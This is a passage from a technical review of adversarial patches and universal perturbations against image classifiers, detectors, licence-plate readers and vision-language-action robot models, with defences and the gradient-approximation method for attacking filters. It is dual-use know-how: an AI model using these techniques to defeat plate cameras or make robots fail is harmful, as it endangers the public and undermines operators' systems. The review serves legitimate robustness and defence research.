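The patch was less effective on Demitasse, a phone app from another developer whose classifier it was not made for, and had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not adapted the colours to what a printer can reproduce. They also advise readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. These results do not fully support their claim that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the camera angle or the type of classifier.

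### How well patches transfer

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer on a much larger scale. The researchers trained ten patches, each for a different label such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar", on three networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). The patches were 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture. During training, the researchers rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees and moved them up to 68 pixels from the centre, but kept their size fixed. They trained each patch on only 20 photographs, going through the set 5,000 times.

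The researchers pasted every patch into the same 5,000 test images and ran the patched images through 127 networks. The table gives figures for eight of the networks, in per cent. The last column is the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in training) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-18 (used in training) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
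| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist faint perturbations | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 |
| Network trained on far more images | 83.8 | 77.4 | 0.8 |

On networks they were not designed to attack, the patches, like universal perturbations, still caused many errors but seldom produced the intended label. That label often ranked high, however. GoogLeNet chose it for 9.0% of the images and ranked it among the five most likely labels for 32.6%.

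Any square pasted over a picture may hide the object, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random patches and found that a network's accuracy depended almost entirely on its clean accuracy. The relationship was weaker with the optimised patches, and networks trained to resist faint perturbations lost less accuracy than expected from their clean accuracy.

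Ready-made patches make testing quicker because they don't have to be optimised again for each network. But a network that withstands ten patches made for other networks may still fail against one made for it, and Pintor and colleagues recommend their collection only as a first check.

### Why a small sticker outweighs the rest of the picture

Brown and colleagues explain the attack by the way ImageNet images are labelled. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. A patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object, so the network classifies the patch and ignores the banana. They expected an object detector, which can report many objects in one picture, to find a toaster where the sticker is and still recognise everything else.

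The idea that a patch works by being salient fits patches trained over many positions better than patches made for a single image. One single-image patch, by Karmon and colleagues, failed when shifted by a pixel. A salient object would still stand out after such a shift, so patches of this kind must depend on precise alignment with the network's filters or the surrounding picture.

Drawing on earlier work, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attribute the power of patches to unusually large activations in the network that drown out the legitimate signal. This is close to the saliency explanation, since salience could plausibly take the form of large activations inside a network.

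Their own experiments suggest that a patch can produce large activations in two ways. They trained printed borders to make a number-plate reader fail. When they left out a penalty on abrupt colour changes, training produced high-contrast specks, which they think overload the network's earliest filters. With the penalty, and with the border drawn in correct perspective, training produced large shapes resembling "w", "3" and "M". They believe the number-plate reader reads these shapes as real characters. They inferred this from how the patterns looked and how well they worked, so it is more a reasonable guess than a measurement. It resembles the finding that the most effective pieces of a universal perturbation are those in which a person can recognise the target class.

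### Smaller, better placed and less visible patches

An attacker can use a smaller patch by giving up some of the sticker's flexibility. Karmon and colleagues' small LaVAN patches, for example, worked when placed in a corner or the background of an image, so they cannot have succeeded by hiding the main object.

An attacker can also optimise the patch's position. Brown and colleagues averaged over positions because whoever places a sticker has little control over where it appears in the frame, but an attacker who edits a digital picture can choose the spot where the patch does the most damage. Pintor and colleagues describe one such method, the Generative Dynamic Patch Attack, which trains a network to produce both a pattern and a location for each image. This is much faster than optimising separately for every image, so defenders can use it to produce training examples.

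An attacker without access to gradients has to search by trial and error. PatchAttack, another method in Pintor and colleagues' review, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. The program chooses the patch's position and texture, using only the classifier's outputs.

Other attacks are designed to make the patch less conspicuous to people. PS-GAN adds visual fidelity to the objective, and the Inconspicuous Adversarial Patch Attack builds a hard-to-notice patch from a single image, using one network to generate candidates and another to judge them. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 attack on robots, generates natural-looking patches with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Requiring a disguise limits the choice of patches, so the best disguised patch can be at most as effective as the best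 undisguised one. Brown and colleagues doubted that disguise was always worthwhile, because many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a person who does notice the patch may take it for art.

### Printing, light, angle and distance

A printer changes the pattern before the camera captures it. It imitates shades with tiny dots of a few inks (halftoning), and the dots spread as the ink soaks into the paper (dot gain). Purnekar (2026) accounts for these effects in an attack on number-plate recognition by passing the pattern through a neural network that simulates printing and scanning at every training step. The optimisation therefore favours patterns that still work after printing and scanning. This extends expectation over transformation from camera effects to printing effects.

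Kalidasu and Ganapathy provide the most detailed measurements of what happens afterwards. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source program that finds the number plate in a picture and then reads its characters, and they knew all of its parameters. To stay within what they argue is legal in Texas, they left the plate uncovered and mounted a printed poster behind it, so that the pattern formed a border. They designed one version to prevent a correct reading and another to make the program read a particular false number, two characters different from the real one.

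They trained the borders on 240 photographs of one car, marking the corners of the plate in each so that the software could draw the border in the right perspective. They also darkened the border at random to imitate changes in light. The poster cost about $50 to print, and the whole attack cost under $100. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code.

Across all the physical tests, the disruptive border reduced correct readings by 49.2%. It reduced them by 72.5% when the researchers inserted it digitally into photographs of the car. The other border produced the chosen false number in 13.8% of the physical photographs and 15.9% of the digital ones.

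Lighting made the largest difference. The disruptive border worked best in full sunlight, with 60.0% fewer correct readings. At night with a camera flash, correct readings instead rose by 35%. Number plates are retroreflective (they send light back towards its source), so the flash made the plate shine against the dull paper border. The researchers had also trained the border to make the program draw its box around the plate and border together. They think this helped the program find a plate that was then easy to read. Printing the border on reflective material might remove the problem, but they did not try it. The flash pictures probably also account for part of the gap between the physical and digital results, because a border added to a photo afterwards does not go dull under a flash.

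The camera's angle mattered surprisingly little. The researchers photographed the car on a grid reaching 50 feet back and 20 feet to either side, and from a drone at heights of up to 3.5 metres. They measured how strongly the program's confidence that it had found a plate was related to the camera's position, using the distance correlation, a statistic that is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and can go up to 1. Without a border, the correlation was 0.53 for the camera's distance and 0.14 for its angle. With the disruptive border, the values were 0.52 and 0.12. The program was worse at finding distant plates with or without the border, and the border did not noticeably increase the effect of angle.

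The training method explains much of this. A more distant camera records fewer pixels, so fine detail blurs and only large shapes remain visible. When the researchers trained the disruptive border without the penalty on abrupt colour changes, the program made 98.7% more correct readings in the digital test than with the full method. When they trained it without the correct perspective, the program made 107% more. Including perspective in training also stops the optimisation from relying on exact pixel alignment, because the spacing between pixels changes with every view.

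These results come from one car, one plate and one program. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that the border would work on other plates or systems, and they chose not to test it on commercial systems.

### Object detectors and the car wrap of 2026

Most physical tests attack object detectors, because systems that use street or car cameras have to locate objects before labelling them. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each a label and a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold and discards boxes that score below it. An attacker can therefore try to hide an object from the detector by lowering its score below the threshold, or try to change its label.

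Researchers extended patches from classifiers to detectors in 2018 and 2019, according to the research organisation RAND. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) describes a printed patch from the Belgian university KU Leuven that hid a person from a detector when worn around the neck. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch not to affect a detector's other findings. The KU Leuven patch had a different aim, so it does not refute them. But it shows that a patch can stop a detector from finding the object around it even when the network can name several things, so having to choose a single label cannot be the whole reason patches work.

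Researchers can also test detectors on photographs of printed patches. Pintor and colleagues describe one such collection, APRICOT, which contains 1,000 photographs taken in public places at various distances and angles and in different light.

The security professional Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a number-plate camera made by Flock Safety, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen presented the test in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he said.

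According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

Even this last result is only weak evidence that the pattern itself had an effect. Carscoops reports no comparison with a plain wrap over the same bodywork and windows, and a car without visible windows may confuse a detector whatever is printed on it. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a toaster, and Pintor and colleagues used random patches, to rule out explanations of this kind. The test also involved only one car.

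The broader claims come from Swearingen. One is that the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%. Another is that the patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors Swearingen tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. Behind the second claim are some 31 million tests, in which a reinforcement-learning program altered a pattern whenever a detector still recognised the object under it. Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes these tests as digital, so they leave open how a printed pattern performs in front of a camera. Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the answer. A crowdfunding campaign for clothes with the patterns had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

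### Driving systems and robots

An attack on a vehicle may not need an optimised patch. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle in front by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The system estimated distance by matching points between images from two cameras. In a repeating pattern, many points look alike, so the system may match the wrong ones. Fences can cause the same error without an attacker. Because the weakness lies in the matching, the researchers found it in conventional algorithms as well as in neural networks.

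Optimised patches are now a threat to robots controlled directly by a neural network. Such a network, often called a vision-language-action model, takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces the robot's next movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tries to make the robot carry out a movement the attacker chose whenever the patch is in view. The attack has a white-box version and a black-box version that uses only the movements the network proposes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, have the simpler goal of making the robot fail. They look for the patch that most changes the network's internal features just before it produces a movement.

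In simulation, Liu and colleagues placed a patch 25 centimetres square beneath the object the robot had to handle. They drew it in correct perspective for two cameras and left out any part that an object would hide. They trained the patch on ten tasks with one robot-control network, FastWAM, then tested it on other tasks and other networks. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed over 400 trials per condition.

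| Control network | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used in training) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM (not used in training) | 99.0 | 92.25 | 36.75 |

On FastWAM, the random patch caused about half as much damage as the optimised one, so that network is easily disrupted by any unfamiliar square under the object. On LaWAM, the random patch did little harm and the optimised one did a great deal, which is good evidence that the pattern itself transferred.

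A printed patch has also disrupted a real robot arm. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports trials with an 18-centimetre square patch and OpenVLA-7B, an open model that controlled the arm using an overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The researchers mounted the patch on a rigid support roughly facing the camera, so the trials did not test the attack at awkward angles.

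## Training the classifier on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the images a classifier learns from. The defender wants the parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the most damaging attack:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over vᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + vᵢ, yᵢ)

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum and the defender's is the outer minimum. Neither can be solved exactly for a deep network, so the defender alternates between them. For each batch of images, the defender runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. The network changes after every batch, so the defender needs new attacks each time. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs, so training takes about eight times as much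 computation.

Against universal perturbations, the maximum moves outside the average:

min over θ of max over v in S of (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ)

Finding a good v takes many images and many steps, and repeating that search for every batch would be far too slow.

Against patches, each image can again have its own attack, and the inner problem becomes

max over r in R and p of L(θ, r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ p, y)

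where p holds the patch's contents and r marks its position. The gradient shows how to change the contents, but the position can only jump from one pixel to another, so the defender needs a separate way to search for it.

Some certified defences, described in later sections, also retrain the network, either to tighten a proof or to improve its accuracy on masked images.

### A fixed pool of patterns

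Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first attempt in 2016. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training set), adding one of the ten at random to each image with probability 0.5. They scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the image's label, because the network overfitted more when they simply added a perturbation to every image.

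They then computed a new pattern against the retrained network, as a real attacker would. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the whole procedure with ten new patterns made for the retrained network, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. Retraining also slightly raised the error rate on clean images.

Mummadi and colleagues think the network overfits to the patterns in the pool, which stay the same while the network's parameters change. This fits the earlier finding that a network has many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations.

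A variant by Perolat and colleagues keeps adding new patterns to the pool. Mummadi and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and found that, at the same clean accuracy, they were less robust than ordinary adversarial training with image-specific attacks. Both methods were also much slower, taking 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch compared with 189.

### Updating the pattern together with the network

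*Universal Adversarial Training* avoids a fixed pool by keeping one pattern and improving it throughout training. Each batch involves two updates:

1. Add the current pattern v to every image and adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss.
2. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to v over the batch, move each value of v by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip v to the limit.

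The pattern carries over from one batch to the next, so a single update to it per batch can be enough. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A variant computes the gradients for the parameters and the pattern in the same pass through the network, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8 and computed a new universal perturbation against each trained network. Retraining adds no separate component for an attacker to get around, so a white-box attack on the retrained network is also an adaptive one. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the approximate amount of computation relative to ordinary training.

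| Training | Clean | New universal perturbation | Image-specific attack, 20 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Image-specific, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Image-specific, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 | 8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 | 2 |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5 | 86.1 | not given | 1 |

Universal training gave the best accuracy under universal attack and took a quarter as much computation as seven-step training. But it protected much less well against image-specific attacks, as expected from the weaker threat model. The network in the second row had 95.2% accuracy under the one-step attack it was trained on, but 0.0% under the 20-step attack.

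On ImageNet, the researchers limited the perturbation's size to 10. No image-specific training had made a network resist changes that large. AlexNet's accuracy under a new universal perturbation rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. For the much larger ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) still cites universal perturbations as a way to defend networks at ImageNet's scale.

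Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a pattern updated so gradually could keep up with the changing network. The size of the updates does matter. When *Universal Adversarial Training* moved the pattern in proportion to the gradient instead of by a full ε, each update hardly reduced the network's accuracy, and the trained network remained relatively vulnerable.

Attacks have also improved since these tests. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* first alters images so that the classifier is harder to fool on them, then trains the pattern on the altered images. This stops the search from settling on weak patterns. Such a method might well lower the figures above.

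Mummadi and colleagues chose a different compromise, shared adversarial training. They split each batch into groups and compute a new pattern for each group in four or five steps, which takes the same amount of computation as image-specific training. If each group contains only one image, the method is identical to image-specific training. As the groups grow, the loss the defender minimises gets closer to the universal risk.

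Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made the network wrong on 75% of images. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 93.3% clean accuracy, this was 14.9. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with clean accuracy of 90%. The second network was robust to perturbations well beyond the maximum size of 14 used in its training. An attacker satisfied with fewer errors would need a smaller perturbation. Shared training also did better when they attacked with the original 2016 algorithm, so the benefit was not limited to one attack algorithm.

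Shared training had a smaller advantage over image-specific training on 200 ImageNet classes. It reached a robustness of 25.6 with 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 23.9 and 71.8% for image-specific training. The undefended network had a robustness of 8.4 and a clean accuracy of 77.6%.

### Training on patches and choosing their position

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimised the patch's contents and position together. At each step they changed the patch's pixels to raise the loss, then checked whether moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right would raise it further. If so, they moved it in the direction that raised the loss most. A version that needed less computation tried only one random direction per step. Each training batch was half patched images and half clean ones.

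The researchers used CIFAR-10 and a collection of German road signs, both with 32 by 32 pixel images. The patches were 8 by 8 pixels (6.25% of the picture) and could not overlap the central 10 by 10 pixels, so that they would not hide the object. To test each network, the researchers made a new patch for each image with full access to the network, using 33 random starts and up to 1,000 steps. They counted an image as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the attack that tries all four directions.

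| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Road signs, clean | Road signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random noise, random position | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimised, one direction tried | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
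| Optimised, four directions tried | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on patched images hardly changed accuracy on clean images, whereas training on faint perturbations usually lowers it. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with classifying clean images.

Training with patches in one position does not protect a network against patches elsewhere. The road-sign network trained with patches fixed near the top left corner was 97.0% accurate when the attacker put the patch there, but only 14.4% accurate when the attacker used random positions.

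Optimising the position may not be worth the extra computation, because each direction tried takes another run of the network. Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit of 50 runs per image, which allowed 50 steps for patches at random positions but only ten for patches that tried four directions. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on random positions reached 64.3% accuracy under attack, higher than any result in the table, while the four-direction network reached only 43.5%. On road signs, trying one direction still worked best. Optimising the patch's contents for longer may therefore help as much as finding a better position.

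The results also depended heavily on how long the attacker searched. Rao and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches and attacked it with patches that were also placed at random, using three starts per image. The network's accuracy was 83% after 25 steps, the number used in training, and 82% after 100, but it fell to 62% after 500 and 43% after 1,000. At 100 steps, the attack would have seemed close to its limit. Accuracy was still falling at 1,000 steps, so the figures in the table may be too high as well.

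### Other sizes and shapes

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, searched for a position and a pattern separately. Their rectangular occlusion attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, keeps the position where it raises the loss most, and then runs projected gradient descent inside the rectangle. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tries the grey rectangle only there.

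They trained one network to recognise ten people's faces, using rectangles that covered 10% of the picture. They trained another to recognise 16 kinds of American road sign, using squares that covered about 5%. They then attacked both with reusable patches like those Brown and colleagues had introduced. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the share of the picture the patch covered. The whole-image rows show networks trained on faint perturbations made for each image, with an L-infinity limit that rose in stages to 16.

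| Network and training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 99 | 81 | 41 | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| Faces, whole-image | 94 | 48 | 34 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Faces, rectangles | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 81 | 24 |
| Signs, ordinary | 98 | 76 | 59 | 41 | 33 | 22 |
| Signs, whole-image | 97 | 87 | 70 | 66 | 51 | 41 |
| Signs, rectangles | 95 | 91 | 88 | 82 | 72 | 59 |

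The networks stayed robust to patches somewhat larger than the training rectangles, but their robustness became unpredictable as the patches grew. When the patch covered 20% of the picture, four face networks that differed only in the training rectangle's shape and the search method scored 57%, 63%, 81% and 92%. When it covered 25%, none scored above 45%.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works because, as Rao and colleagues point out, a reusable patch is a weak attack. Their results support this. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the error rate was 74.8% with a reusable patch and 100% with image-specific patches. After training with four directions, the rates fell to 9.1% and 45.1%.

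Wu and colleagues ran a harder test with stickers on stop signs, optimising the stickers separately for each image. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 25%, while the network trained on squares kept 90.5%. The stickers were small rectangles whose positions the researchers had fixed in advance, so the attacker could not move them. The test used only 40 stop signs, and this version of the training reduced clean accuracy on all the signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

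Shape seems to matter less than size or position. Wu and colleagues trained only on rectangles, but the face network also resisted patterned spectacle frames much better than networks with whole-image training did. Both kinds of network held up well against a large triangle, a heart, and a mixture of triangles and a circle.

### A pool of patches for an object detector

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, applied patch training to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. An image may contain many objects, each with many possible patch positions, so they consider it impractical to compute a new patch at every training step. They instead prepared a pool of patches and looked for a faster way to make a varied pool.

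Incremental patch generation optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, and then continues optimising it on a new sample. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the standard method took 49 hours to produce one. The patches were slightly weaker, hiding 60.0% of objects on average compared with 66.9%.

Lee and colleagues retrained the detector with 50 of these patches, using equal numbers of patched and clean images. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The share of objects hidden by the training patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but newly generated patches still hid 58.8% of objects from the retrained detector. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement in robustness, but the detector remains almost as vulnerable to an attacker who makes a new patch.

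The improvement on the training patches may be partly an artefact. On a standard measure of detection quality, the retrained detector scored 0.755 on images with those patches and 0.468 on clean ones. A patch should not make detection easier, so the patched test may have included images the detector had already trained on.

Squares of random noise hid 52.5% of objects from the detector before retraining and 17.8% afterwards. The detector therefore seems to have learned to handle covered objects and familiar patches, but not patches optimised against its new parameters. Training on a varied pool of patches worked no better here than training on the ten patterns from 2016, which did reduce the fooling rate by 17.5 percentage points.

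### From patches to whole-image perturbations and back

In tests by Wu and colleagues, training on faint whole-image perturbations gave mixed protection against patches. It helped the road-sign network at every patch size. The face network did worse than an undefended one against patches covering 5% or 10% of the picture, and better only against larger ones. Pintor and colleagues also found some benefit in their ImageNet tests with ready-made patches.

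Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, attacking their rectangle-trained networks with image-specific changes to the whole picture. With an L-infinity limit of 2, the undefended face network was 44% accurate, and the rectangle-trained versions were between 33% and 41% accurate. With a limit of 8, all of them were 0% accurate. Rectangle training did help the road-sign networks, which were 39% to 47% accurate at a limit of 8, compared with 25% for the undefended network, but the benefit had almost gone at 16. Wu and colleagues conclude that patch training is "largely unhelpful" against such attacks, which fits the face results but slightly understates the benefit for road signs.

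They did not try universal perturbations on these networks, and a network that scores zero here could still resist a shared pattern.

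## Cleaning the image before it is classified

A filter alters each image before it is classified, to destroy any pattern an attacker may have added. If f is the classifier and T the filter, the defended system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x) for an image x. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it changes the classifier's parameters. A filter leaves them unchanged, so an operator can add one to a network that is already in use.

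The operator does not know which images have been attacked, so the filter T has to process all of them. It should therefore leave an ordinary image x almost unchanged (T(x) ≈ x). Attackers later exploited this requirement.

### Filters against patches

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, compared patches to watermarks, which are visible marks laid over a picture, and adapted watermark-removal methods to remove patches. Other researchers call this defence digital watermarking, although it adds no watermark. Removing a patch is easy if the defender knows where it is. When Hayes filled in the known area from the surrounding pixels, VGG-19 returned to its original label on 99% of images that had carried a targeted patch covering 2% of the picture.

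In practice, the defender has to find the patch first. Hayes used a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the predicted label. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are thinly scattered, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map from the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the image, ignoring negative signals inside the network.
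2. Mark every pixel whose influence exceeds a threshold.
3. Fill small holes in the marked regions, and unmark any region below a minimum area.
4. Black out the pixels that are still marked, and classify the result.

On 400 ImageNet images, the filter restored VGG-19's label for 98.0% of targeted single-image patches and 95.9% of "toaster" patches, again at 2% of the picture. When the patches covered a quarter of the picture, it restored only 15.3% and 9.0% respectively. Weak attacks were also harder to remove, because a patch that barely works leaves a fainter trace on the saliency map. When the attacker stopped optimising as soon as any wrong label appeared, the filter restored the label for only 63.0% of patches covering 2% of the picture.

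Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, relied on a different property of patches, which is that neighbouring pixels inside them tend to differ sharply. Their filter is

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

where g(x) measures local change at each pixel and λ sets the filter's strength. This "gradient" is the difference between neighbouring pixel values and has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss. To compute g, the filter combines the horizontal and vertical changes at each pixel and rescales them so that they run from 0 to 1 across the image. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block where the average is 0.1 or less, so that calm areas stay as they were.

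Despite its name, the filter darkens pixels instead of blurring them. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a g of 0.2 drops from 200 to 108. The filter caps λg at 1, so any pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues compared several filters on Inception-v3 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They placed single-image patches near the border, where they were unlikely to hide the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the side length of the patch. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

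| Filter | No patch | 42 pixels | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Median filter | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 37.2 |

With smoothing, the patches made almost no difference, but the attack that produced them was not adaptive.

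### Filters against universal perturbations

A universal perturbation covers the whole image, so a defender can't find it and cut it out. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, to correct each image before it reaches the classifier. They kept the classifier's parameters fixed and trained the rectifier so that the classifier would give the corrected image the same label as the clean original. They computed 20 real perturbations for each norm and combined them at random to make a training set of 250 perturbations.

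A separate detector checks the rectifier's changes to the image, broken down into coarse and fine detail. If the detector finds signs of a perturbation, the classifier receives the corrected image, and otherwise it receives the original. Correcting clean images sometimes lowered accuracy by 1% to 2%.

On GoogLeNet, the detector correctly identified 98.5% of images as clean or perturbed in a test with new perturbations of L-infinity size 10. The complete defence preserved 96.4% of the classifier's clean accuracy. Half of the test images were clean, which makes that figure less impressive, since a classifier that failed on every perturbed image would still have scored 50% on this measure. If the defence did no harm to the clean half, it preserved about 93% of the accuracy on the perturbed half, which is still a large improvement.

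Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, moved the cleaning inside the classifier. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, and each channel is a map of how well one small set of weights matches the layer's input at each position. Borkar and colleagues showed that some channels are much more exposed to a perturbation than others:

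‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

Here r is the change in the layer's input, e is the resulting change in the channel, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the channel's weights. The bound holds because each value in the channel is a weighted sum of inputs. If no input changes by more than 10, the channel can't change by more than 30 when the absolute weights add up to 3, or by more than 5 when they add up to 0.5.

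Borkar and colleagues then tested how much of the damage comes through the exposed channels. They took 1,000 perturbed images and removed the perturbation's effect from the most exposed half of the channels in CaffeNet's first layer. Accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. A defender cannot do this, because it requires the clean version of each image, so the researchers trained small networks to rebuild the exposed channels. They used these networks in at most six layers and left the classifier's parameters unchanged.

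Selective feature regeneration brought accuracy under attack to within 3.4 percentage points of clean accuracy across five ImageNet networks. ResNet-152's accuracy under attack rose from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 79%.

Feature regeneration also worked better than the rectifying network against perturbations larger than those used in training. Borkar and colleagues trained both defences with an L-infinity limit of 10, then raised the attacker's limit to 15. In a test where half the images were clean, feature regeneration preserved 95.2% of CaffeNet's clean accuracy, compared with 60.3% for the rectifying network and 54.3% with no defence.

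The rectifying network also did poorly against unfamiliar kinds of pattern. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that the network cut the fooling rate of the original 2016 attack on GoogLeNet from 78.5% to 21.4%, but cut that of a newer attack, a refinement of Fast Feature Fool, only from 83.5% to 52.5%. Bilateral smoothing, a standard filter that averages nearby pixels of similar colour, reduced the newer attack's fooling rate to 22.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 69.7% to 60.3%. Feature regeneration seems to generalise better. In tests of six attacks it had not been trained on, again with half the images clean, it preserved 84.0% to 97.6% of clean accuracy.

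### Getting gradients through a filter

None of these patterns was designed with the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including the filter, and many filters contain steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Raising a value from 101 to 102 leaves the output at 100, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't tell which way to change the pixel. The system is still vulnerable, because raising the value to 106 changes the output to 110.

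*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way around this problem, backward pass differentiable approximation. To compute a gradient, software first runs the image forward through the system to get the loss, then works backwards from the loss to the pixels. The attacker uses the real filter in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Since T(x) ≈ x, the simplest approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a gradient of 1. For an attacked image x̂, this gives

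∇ₓ f(T(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at T(x̂)

One step of a patch attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real filter on the patched image.
2. Classify the filtered image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
4. Use that gradient to update the patch in the unfiltered image.

Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack often needs more steps, but the directions are usually good enough for it to succeed. The attacker has to keep the real filter in the forward pass, because using the identity there too would mean attacking the undefended classifier.

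### How the two patch filters failed

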